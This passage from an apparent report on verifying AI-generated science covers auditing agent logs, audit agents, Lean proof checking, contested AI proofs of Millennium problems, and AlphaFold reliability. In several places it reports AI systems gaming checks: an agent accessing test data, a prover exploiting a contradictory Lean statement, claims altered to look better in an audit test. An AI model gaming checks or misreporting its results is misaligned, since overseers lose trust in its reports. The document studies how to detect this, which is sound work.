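| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

A coin toss would score 50 per cent, so the paper alone was almost useless to this auditor. The gain was largest for leakage, which makes sense because the evidence for it is usually a line of code that splits the data.

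The version published in *PNAS* in October 2026, *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), gives different figures, 53.7 per cent from the paper alone and 81.5 per cent with logs and code. Liu and colleagues quote the *PNAS* figures. The journal version also has a fifth category, dataset fabrication, for the undisclosed subsets and invented data found in the leakage experiment.

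The new category cannot explain the whole rise. If the original four had still averaged 74.0 per cent and all five counted equally, the fifth would have needed an impossible 111.5 per cent to raise the average to 81.5. The auditor or the test cases must have changed as well. The later figures are the ones to cite, but the earlier ones are still useful because they include full results for each fault. Both versions lead to the same conclusion about logs.

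Neither figure shows how such an auditor would perform at a journal. Half of the projects in the test had the fault, and the auditor's instructions specified which fault to look for. Suppose instead that 10 of 100 submissions are faulty. At the preprint's overall rates, the auditor would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag 27 of the 90 clean ones, so only 8 of its 35 flags would be right. It would still be useful for deciding which papers a person should examine first, but an editor who rejected every flagged paper would mostly reject sound work.

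### Varying the choices

A result can pass every check described so far and still depend on a choice that could reasonably have been made differently. Luo's leakage experiment shows how much an agent's answer can vary between runs. Agent Laboratory attempted the same task five times with the same instructions, and 20 per cent of the labels were wrong throughout the data. Its test accuracies were 49.8, 49.8, 50.2, 53.6 and 77.7 per cent. A researcher who saw only one of these runs would, in four cases out of five, have concluded that the rule was nearly impossible to learn.

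Results can vary just as widely between agents. Queen and colleagues gave six systems the same set of about 40,000 measurements of variable stars and had them sort the stars into seven types. The resulting models scored between 63.4 and 86.2 per cent on the same test data. DiscoveryAgent's model scored highest, using 46 features of each star's light. Kosmos's model used 175 and scored within about a point of it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

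In both cases the test data showed which attempts had failed. Most scientific questions have no known answers to check against. If six agents gave the microbiologist six estimates of how well the mutation protects bacteria, she could not rank them by accuracy, because the true value is what her study was meant to find.

To find out which choices produced a disagreement between analyses, an auditor can list the choices, change one at a time, and then try them in combination. Two treatments of the blanks, three antibiotic doses and two ways of measuring growth make 12 analyses, which software can run in minutes. If the mutation helps in all 12, the finding is fairly robust. If the effect appears at only one dose, the paper should limit its claim to that dose.

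In her data, the result depends on how the code treats blanks, because the effect disappears when the code deletes them. A blank means that the antibiotic killed the culture, so one of the analyses is wrong, and it would be a mistake to report the disagreement as uncertainty and place the true difference somewhere in between. Varying the choices shows her which ones change the result, but she needs her knowledge of the experiment to decide which version to believe.

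For the same reason, agreement among agents is weak evidence that an analysis is right. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, and agents from different companies may have learned the same routine from the same textbooks. If most of the AI-written programs deleted the blanks, a majority vote would pick the wrong analysis.

### When the log is too long to read

Queen and colleagues acknowledge that a scientist cannot read what may be millions of lines of logs and code before every decision. Their solution is an audit agent, a second AI system with access to the complete record. A scientist can ask it why the research agent took a certain step, which result supports a claim, or whether it can reproduce a figure.

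The audit agent depends on an orderly record. DiscoveryAgent saves each request, the resulting report and a copy of the code together as a checkpoint that researchers can return to. An audit agent traced some suspicious stored predictions to the download of the test data and identified the round of research in which it had happened. The team then went back to the checkpoint at the end of round five and continued from there under tighter restrictions.

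To test the approach, the team took 50 claims from each of three research systems and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. The auditor had to find the altered claims and was scored with the F measure from the tumour example, with β = 1. It scored 0.965 when it used DiscoveryAgent's records and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three models. It scored lower with the records of Kosmos and of an ordinary coding agent, and between 0.135 and 0.315 without any records.

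The problems that auditors missed show why a complete log may not be enough. Someone had removed a warning from the coding agent's report that it had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors overlooked this. The evidence was in the files but scattered across separate experiments. In the Kosmos records, only three of six auditors noticed that a figure had risen from 44.3 to 58.7 per cent, because the summary referred to another file for the true value.

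The team also ran a small trial in which eight reviewers each had an hour to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. The four with only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 planted errors, and the four who also had the audit agent and the checkpoints found 3.5. This trial is the source of the claim in the team's abstract that scientists with audit agents find 14 times as many valid errors as those doing manual review.

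That number warrants caution because the groups were tiny and the developers were testing their own product. More importantly, the second group had both the research records and the audit agent, so the trial cannot show how much each helped. Some planted errors may have been nearly impossible to find from the code alone. Of the 33 problems the second group reported, 19 matched no planted error, and a journal would need someone to check which of those were real.

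Other tools help people deal with a large number of papers rather than a long log. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents charts for overseeing a system that writes papers faster than people can read them. Pal and Mueller tried it on 103 papers from FARS, an agent that produced more than 166 papers in a little over 417 hours. The charts show which criticisms recur in automated reviews and which papers look unusual enough to deserve a person's time. Low-scoring papers were more often criticized for, among other things, weak comparisons with other methods and insufficient statistical checks. But the tool works from papers and reviews, so it would not reveal discarded runs, and Pal and Mueller say it does not validate scientific claims.

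An auditor rarely needs to read a long log from beginning to end. Auditors can start from the paper's main claim, work back to the run that produced it, and open other parts of the record only when something does not fit. If an audit agent flags a problem, the auditor can open the lines it cites, which is much quicker than finding them. The agent may fail to mention other problems, so the auditor should make a few checks without it, such as counting the runs and tracking the number of rows through the analysis.

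Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require complete logs and code for studies that AI systems conducted on their own, while allowing for the cost of storage and for systems whose owners keep the details secret. An editor could also ask for a one-page index with a line for each run, giving its date, the data it used, its result and whether it appears in the paper. The microbiologist's index would have nine lines, so a reviewer could read it in a minute and ask about the eight results she left out.

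## Checking proofs and derivations written by AI

A reader can judge a mathematical proof without knowing how an AI system found it. If every step follows from earlier ones, the theorem is true however many failed attempts came before it. A reviewer of a data analysis, by contrast, needs the log because the finished paper may leave out discarded runs. Software can also check the steps of a proof, which makes mathematics the field best suited to checking AI's work. But the software only confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the file, and people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they wanted.

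### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains definitions and theorems that people have already formalized (translated into Lean). In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says Mathlib is his main reason for using Lean and reports that AI models have made it possible for mathematicians to formalize their own papers.

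A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, an early report on an AI prover, includes a simple example. The statement is that if x < 2 and |x − 2| = p, then x − p = 2 − 2p. The proof goes as follows:

1. Since x is less than 2, x − 2 is negative, so |x − 2| = 2 − x.
2. Therefore p = 2 − x, or x = 2 − p.
3. Subtracting p from both sides gives x − p = 2 − 2p.

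For the first step, the Lean proof cites Mathlib's rule about the absolute value of a negative number and shows that x − 2 is negative. If the author had left out the assumption that x < 2, Lean would have rejected the proof at this step.

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains how two parts of Lean process a proof. A large elaborator fills in shortcuts and translates the proof into a minimal logical language, and a small kernel then checks the translated proof step by step. The kernel should reject any faulty proof the elaborator produces, so users mainly have to trust the small kernel.

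Kernels can have bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, mentions a recent soundness bug, which could let a false proof through. The usual protection is to check a proof with several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written kernels in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

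### What the checker leaves to people

In Xataka's summary, Buzzard proposes four questions for any proof "checked in Lean". Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Software can mostly answer the last three. Answering the first requires someone who knows the subject, and this question matters more when an AI wrote the code, because a system trained to get proofs accepted may do so in a way that no mathematician intended.

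OpenAI's report contains a real example of a problem stated incorrectly in Lean. The problem concerns two functions, evidently f(x) = ax + b and g(x) = bx + a, where a and b are different and f(g(x)) − g(f(x)) = b − a. The task is to prove that a + b = 0, which is true. But the Lean version never defines g. Instead, it assumes both that f(x) = ax + b and that f(x) = bx + a. Setting x = 0 gives f(0) = b and f(0) = a, so a and b must be equal, which contradicts the assumption that they are different.

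No function can satisfy all these assumptions. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would also have accepted a proof that a + b = 17. The AI's proof soon substitutes x = 0, where the contradiction is easiest to find. OpenAI offered this proof as an example of "multiple non-trivial reasoning steps".

A statement can look right but mean something unexpected because of how its terms are defined. Ordinary mathematics leaves division by zero undefined, but Mathlib defines x/0 as 0 so that division returns a value for every pair of numbers. This causes no contradiction, because rules such as x/x = 1 still require x to be nonzero. But it can mislead a reader who assumes the ordinary definition.

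Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the curve (x² − 1)/(x − 1) reaches zero at some positive x. Since x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), the fraction equals x + 1 everywhere except at x = 1, where it is undefined. It is zero only at x = −1, so the answer is no. But an AI system could give the researcher this theorem:

```
theorem reaches_zero :
    ∃ x : ℝ, 0 < x ∧ (x^2 - 1) / (x - 1) = 0 :=
  ⟨1, by norm_num⟩
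```

The second line is the claim that some positive real number x makes the fraction zero. The last line uses x = 1, where the fraction is 0/0, which Lean evaluates to 0. The proof is valid, but the statement it proves is not the one the researcher meant. If she adds the condition x ≠ 1, the statement becomes unprovable. A reader should therefore check whether the denominator of any division in a formal statement can be zero. Subtraction needs similar care, because Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers.

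Misunderstandings of this kind occur in serious attempts too. In a discussion archived by the Lean community, the person who wrote an earlier claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, admitted that he had not fully understood how Lean handles domain restrictions, the limits on which inputs a definition covers.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, but a file can add more. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Authors can also write `sorry` in place of an unfinished step, and the file will still compile, with a warning. Once the file has compiled, a reviewer can check for both in seconds with the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem depends on and shows any use of `sorry`.

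Users in another Lean community discussion recommend giving authors a separate challenge file that contains the statement to be proved and imports nothing beyond Mathlib. A tool called Comparator can then check that a submitted proof proves that statement, so an author cannot change the statement unnoticed.

Lean doesn't check whether a result is important or new. It would accept a proof of a trivial fact, or of a theorem someone proved 30 years ago, just as it would accept a proof of a century-old conjecture.

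### Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a flow can break down, and included a written proof and a Lean version. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, around 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and formalizing and checking it took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence in the result. Three days after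 the announcement, Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled and described the institute's evaluation as deliberately unhurried.

The exact statement proved matters here. Clay's description offers four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one would settle the problem. OpenAI says it proved C and D, which let the solver choose a smooth external force acting on the fluid. This fits the official wording but leaves open whether a fluid can break down without such a force. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid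 equations* adds that nobody outside the team had checked the claim.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had earlier accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. A formal proof does not help resolve such a dispute, because it contains no record of where the ideas came from.

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. It described the result as part of a Millennium problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the Lean code, once released, showed this description to be "extremely misleading". He says OpenAI proved only "weak existence", which the official problem description excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. This objection concerns the statement that was proved, so it would hold even if the proof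 were flawless. Woit is a harsh critic of publicity in physics, but readers can test his objection by comparing the formal statement with the problem description.

### Certifying the Riemann proof

On the same day as the fluid paper, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after working through Buzzard's four questions.

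The statement was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The communities then put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

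To test the proof itself, they ran several independent checkers on the export. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Working on an export also protected the checkers from any malicious code in the original files. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

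The Hindustan Times article that mentions the missing numerical certificate also reported that nobody outside the two teams had yet confirmed that either proof's formal statement matched the actual problem. The communities' account describes that check for the Riemann proof, so the newspaper's warning is out of date there, but it still applies to the November fluid paper.

| Claim | Announced | Lean coverage | Status in the latest reports |
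|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid breakdown with an external force (OpenAI) | 8 September 2026 | Proof formalized | Clay called it "apparently" settled and is still evaluating it |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October 2026 | Fewer than half | Three withdrawn and 14 revised; many unchecked |
| Existence of pure Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | 26 October 2026 | Code released | Critic says it does not meet Clay's definition of existence |
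| Fluid breakdown without an external force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 20 November 2026 | Required numerical certificate missing | No outside check reported |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | 20 November 2026 | Proof formalized | Certified on 21 November; no prize decision |

### How many answers to open problems survive

One proof that passes careful checking gives little idea of how often AI answers to open problems are right. To judge that, a reader needs to know how many problems the system attempted, how many it appeared to solve, and how many of those solutions experts confirmed. Companies often publish only the number of apparent solutions.

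The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, replied that "open" there means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The literature search was useful, but none of the ten solutions was new. A Lean check would not have caught the mistake, because the old proofs may all be correct.

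OpenAI's October release is much larger and comes with a figure for the number of attempts. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, in 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. The ratio of groups to problems, about 9 per cent, is not a success rate, because a group may cover several problems, OpenAI left out results it judged minor, and many of the published proofs may be wrong.

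Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to OpenAI's repository. Buzzard says that around 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code. The figures differ partly because some of the code does not cover the paper's main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, quotes Buzzard's finding that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

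Buzzard points out that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem. For about 250 theorems, the code at least states the main result. In mid-November, he said nobody had yet systematically run his tests on the release.

The first known failures were among the papers without Lean code. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the two that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

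Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4 per cent, but that is a minimum, because it counts only errors found within a day. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that he expects most results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the papers without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. With that list, mathematicians could see which kinds of problem the model handles well.

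Poor writing makes the remaining papers harder to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have rejected it as a journal editor. The writer also asked ChatGPT about one high-profile result, and the reply described it as "a serious hallucination". Neither response identifies an error in the proof. For a paper that only a few specialists can follow, an editor should ask the authors for a Lean proof of the main theorem, then have the specialists focus on checking the statement.

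### Derivations in physics and other fields

Most scientific derivations have no formal version. A physicist starts with an equation that describes part of the world, makes approximations, and arrives at a formula. An AI system can make mistakes at any of these stages, and fluent algebra makes them hard to see. Readers can find many of them with a few traditional checks, without following every line.

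Suppose an AI assistant derives the speed v of a small ball of mass m falling from rest through a thick liquid. Gravity pulls the ball down with force mg, and the liquid resists with force bv, where b is a constant. The equation of motion is:

m × dv/dt = mg − bv

The correct solution is v = (mg/b)(1 − e^(−bt/m)). The table shows three wrong answers that the assistant might give.

| Wrong answer | Check that exposes it | What the check finds |
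|---|---|---|
| (mg/b)(1 − e^(−bt)) | Units | The exponent has units of kilograms, but it must be a pure number |
| (mg/b)(1 + e^(−bt/m)) | Limiting case | At t = 0 the speed is 2mg/b, but the ball starts at rest |
| (mg/b) tanh(bt/m) | Numerical test | The speed is about 20 per cent too high at t = m/b |

The last answer is the most dangerous because it passes the first two checks. Its units are right, the ball starts at rest with acceleration g, and it approaches the correct steady speed, mg/b. But the formula has the form of a textbook solution for a different law, in which resistance grows with the square of the speed. An assistant could easily produce it by mistaking the problem for that standard case.

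To test it numerically, a reader can measure speed in units of mg/b and time in units of m/b, which simplifies the equation to dv/dt = 1 − v. Starting from v = 0, she takes ten time steps of 0.1, adding 0.1 × (1 − v) to the speed at each step, and gets 0.651. The correct formula gives 0.632 at that time and the wrong one gives 0.762. With 100 steps of 0.01 she gets 0.634, so the difference from 0.632 comes from the step size. She can do this in a spreadsheet without seeing the assistant's derivation.

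She can also substitute the formula back into the equation. The tanh formula satisfies dv/dt = 1 − v² instead of dv/dt = 1 − v, which reveals both the error and its likely source.

For a longer derivation, someone should derive the result again by another method without seeing the first answer. As with data analyses, asking the same model again is a weaker test. If the two derivations disagree, the researcher can compare intermediate results to find the first one that differs.

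All of these checks assume that the starting equation is right. If the ball falls fast enough for resistance to grow with the square of its speed, the correct solution to this equation will give the wrong speed, and only a measurement or knowledge of fluids will reveal the problem. Likewise, checking a proof in Lean won't reveal that it proves the wrong statement. Approximations in physics add a further difficulty because each holds only under certain conditions. A reader should ask the assistant to list its approximations, then check the size of each neglected term with realistic numbers.

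An expert who supervises a whole derivation may still be unable to vouch for every part of it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a note in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose an approach based on a simpler problem that he understood, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. In a footnote, Alpöge conceded that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". He could rely on Lean to check those parts, but a physicist in the same position would have to find an independent test for each one.

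### Whether a proof needs to be understood

Mathematicians disagree about how much a verified proof is worth when nobody understands it. The dispute is partly about certainty, where the case for formal proof is strong. According to Xataka, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years of review, a panel of twelve referees was only "99% sure" it was correct. Hales then organized a project to check the proof by computer, and the project finished in 2014.

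James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99 per cent confident in the Riemann proof, Hindustan Times reports. No person could read the proof in full, yet within days he was about as confident in it as the Kepler referees were in theirs after four years. Many published theorems depend on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true. If the proof is correct, that assumption is no longer unproved, whether or not anyone can explain why the hypothesis holds.

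The objection is that mathematicians wanted more than confirmation of the hypothesis, which most already believed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, of UCLA, saying in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If nobody can extract those ideas from 17 million lines of code, mathematicians cannot use them on other problems. Maynard himself found the result "slightly unsatisfying", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

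The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules reflect both aims. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, remain there for at least two years and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. In December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledged that the rules predate much of today's formal verification, but defended their principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The institute expects that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the Riemann proof will be arduous.

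Both sides are right about different claims. Anyone who can compile the code, run an independent checker and read Mathlib's statement can scrutinize the claim that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The claim that the proof contains an important new idea is not yet open to the same scrutiny, because reviewers need an explanation they can follow. In Ratti's account of control, mathematicians have tracking, since the proof meets a standard they accept, but they lack much of the tracing. It would be unreasonable to treat the theorem as unproved until someone can explain it, but a prize committee or journal that also values explanation can reasonably wait.

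That explanation will need checking too, because Lean does not check whether an explanation in English matches the formal proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft guide to the methods in the Riemann proof, and Woit reports that other groups began using AI agents to write explanations of the Yang–Mills code within hours of its release. A "blueprint", which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of the formalized statements and their dependencies, can help readers compare each step of an explanation with the corresponding formal statement and find any step that has none.

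## Using predictions from a model whose workings cannot be read

Unlike a proof, a neural network's prediction has no steps to check. The microbiologist can measure the structure of her mutated protein, which may take months, or decide now how far to rely on AlphaFold's prediction that the drug pocket is narrower.

### Justifying a result by the process behind it

Process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, a researcher can justify relying on a model's prediction without knowing how the model produced it, just as people can reasonably trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019) and called the result computational reliabilism.

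*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) lists the four kinds of evidence that Durán and Formanek accept. Developers can verify that the program computes what they intended and validate its outputs against measurements. They can test whether the result holds when the inputs or settings change slightly. They can check how well the same methods have worked before. Finally, experts can judge whether the tool and its assumptions suit the problem.

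In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning. He adds that a tool's categories should fit what scientists already know, and that other researchers should have debated and replicated its results. No single piece of evidence is decisive, and how much each piece counts depends on what the tool is used for. He calls a tool reliable if it would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, which is a stronger claim than saying it has been right so far.

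One of Durán's examples shows that a model can score highly and still be unreliable. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish "criminals" from "non-criminals". It scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the photographs of the two groups probably differed in some way. But the test could not show that the difference was related to crime. Durán considers the network unreliable for its purpose because it does not incorporate what researchers know about criminality, including how laws define it.

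Durán also thinks that looking inside this network would have done little to justify its outputs. That may be so, but it could have helped to discredit them. If an analysis had shown, for instance, that the network relied on how the photographs were taken, that would have been a good reason to reject it.

### When a good record does not carry over

The main objection to computational reliabilism is that a tool that succeeded on past cases may fail on new ones. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which he says gave accurate diagnoses and treatments for cancer patients in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. He concludes that a tool may be reliable in one setting and not in another. This reply is reasonable, but users still have to work out whether the tool is reliable for their own case.

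*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, a philosophy paper about AlphaFold, argues that if nobody has measured a protein's structure, scientists have no data to validate the prediction against, and no general theory of protein folding that an expert could use to judge it. The paper accepts that computational reliabilism supports general trust in AlphaFold, but concludes that reliabilism cannot explain how such predictions become scientific knowledge.

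A reliabilist can answer that validation is meant to test the process, not each output. If AlphaFold correctly predicts 100 structures that could not have been in its training data, that is evidence that its next prediction will also be correct. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the next protein resembles those 100.

Humphreys raised a different problem: a tool may be right nearly every time and still make a few terrible mistakes. If face-recognition software identifies the wrong person as a murderer, he thinks this may be reason enough to stop calling it reliable, even though its success rate has barely changed. Durán's reply, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), attributes such errors to inadequate, incorrect or missing evidence of reliability. Scientists can therefore look for the problem in that evidence and suspend or revise their judgement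 of the tool.

He illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its first launch. Its guidance software failed when a value for horizontal velocity exceeded 32,767, the most its storage format could hold. Engineers had reused that part of the software from Ariane 4 without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket. Durán is right that a proper check would have found the fault. But the software had a good record on Ariane 4, so the example also supports the objection about new cases.

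Schmidt and Blatt add that reliability depends on the user as well as the tool. If a robot's display shows "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. They also criticize the theory because it does not specify how often a process must be right to count as reliable, and they argue that this depends on the harm an error could do. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) questions whether anyone can assess a tool's reliability without considering its internal features.

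### How AlphaFold performs on unseen proteins

CASP, the competition on unpublished structures, takes place every two years, and independent assessors score the results. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 round, which had 101 targets. Most of the successful methods used some version of AlphaFold. For most single proteins, the best predictions matched experiment about as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that none of the single-protein targets had its overall fold predicted wrongly. Computed structures have also helped experimenters correct minor errors in their own structures.

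Results were weaker for other kinds of target. Antibodies bound to the molecules they recognize remained difficult to predict, with poor scores for three of the eight targets. For RNA, a molecule related to DNA, deep learning did no better than older methods, probably because there are far fewer known RNA structures to learn from. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) reports that the AlphaFold 3 server beat AlphaFold 2 on the easier targets but not on the harder ones.

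A predicted protein structure with the right overall fold can still be wrong in details that matter to a drug designer. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared 102 predictions with maps of electron density, which show where the atoms are in a crystal. They made the maps without using the published structures, so the maps were not biased towards those structures. They also compared pairs of structures of the same protein from different types of crystal to see how much two experiments normally differ.

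The team looked at side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the protein's backbone and often touch a drug. Among side chains that AlphaFold had placed with moderate or high confidence, 7 per cent clearly contradicted the experimental data, compared with 2 per cent for the pairs of crystal structures. The team then checked 733 amino acids that the original publications had mentioned by name, and again 7 per cent were incompatible with the data. AlphaFold was therefore no more accurate for the amino acids that interested biologists most.

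### What the confidence scores mean

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the predicted distances between nearby atoms match those in the true structure. A score of 90 does not mean a 90 per cent chance of being right. Terwilliger and colleagues measured the errors at different scores in ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are typically about 1.5 Å apart.

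| AlphaFold's confidence score | Median error | Share of positions wrong by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Higher scores go with smaller errors, so the scores are useful, but one position in ten in the top group was wrong by more than 2 Å. The share of amino acids scoring above 90 also varies by species. It is 73 per cent in the bacterium *E. coli* and 36 per cent in human proteins.

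The score also describes only local structure. The predicted halves of a protein can each be accurate but sit at the wrong angle to each other. In the parts that AlphaFold predicted with moderate or high confidence, the typical error in the distance between two atoms rose from 0.1 Å for close neighbours to 0.7 Å for atoms about 50 Å apart.

Suppose the microbiologist's predicted pocket is 0.5 Å narrower than the pocket in the ordinary protein. Even for amino acids that score above 90, the median position error is 0.6 Å, which is larger than this difference. To rely on the difference, she would need evidence that the errors in the two predictions largely cancel out. The versions of AlphaFold that Terwilliger and colleagues tested also did not account for a bound drug, which can change the pocket's shape.

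### Where AlphaFold may be remembering

Proteins that switch between two very different folds are a good test of whether AlphaFold has learned general rules, because knowing one fold is not enough to predict the other. *Fold-switching proteins* reports that neither AlphaFold 2 nor AlphaFold 3 consistently predicts both folds.

Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold 2's architecture after removing alternative protein shapes from the training data. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that their version predicted 57 per cent of the alternative shapes correctly, mostly where the change was small or moderate. It consistently failed on fold-switching proteins whose second shape was not in its training data.

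The original AlphaFold 2 correctly predicts some of these second shapes. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* argues that the most direct explanation is recall of structures from its training data. The paper considers it less likely that the broader training data taught the model better general principles, because the same architecture performs nearly as well with 10,000 training structures as with more than 100,000. Retraining AlphaFold 2 without those shapes would be a decisive test, but it would take a great deal of computing.

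Other proteins have disordered regions, which lack a fixed shape. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* reports that in some cases AlphaFold 3 wrongly gives an ordered structure to 22 per cent of the amino acids in these regions. According to *The physics-AI dialogue in drug design*, AlphaFold 2's confidence scores are also too high for thousands of disordered regions that fold only when they bind to something or undergo chemical modification.

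### Knowledge or hypothesis

Biologists often use AlphaFold's structures without measuring them first. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* asks whether they then have scientific knowledge, and sets out three claims that cannot all be true if nobody can access the principles AlphaFold uses:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
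3. Scientific knowledge cannot be wholly inaccessible to every human.

The paper accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. It suggests that AlphaFold contains an implicit principle of protein folding, which science as an enterprise can know even though no individual scientist does. It supports the first claim partly by noting that scientists use predicted and measured structures in the same way. It supports the second by comparing AlphaFold's success rate to lottery odds, since someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins still does not know that their own ticket will lose.

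However, scientists may be wrong to treat the two kinds of structure alike, so their practice does not show that the predictions are knowledge. The paper also assumes that AlphaFold has found a principle of folding. Evidence from fold-switching proteins suggests that at least some of its successes may come from memorization.

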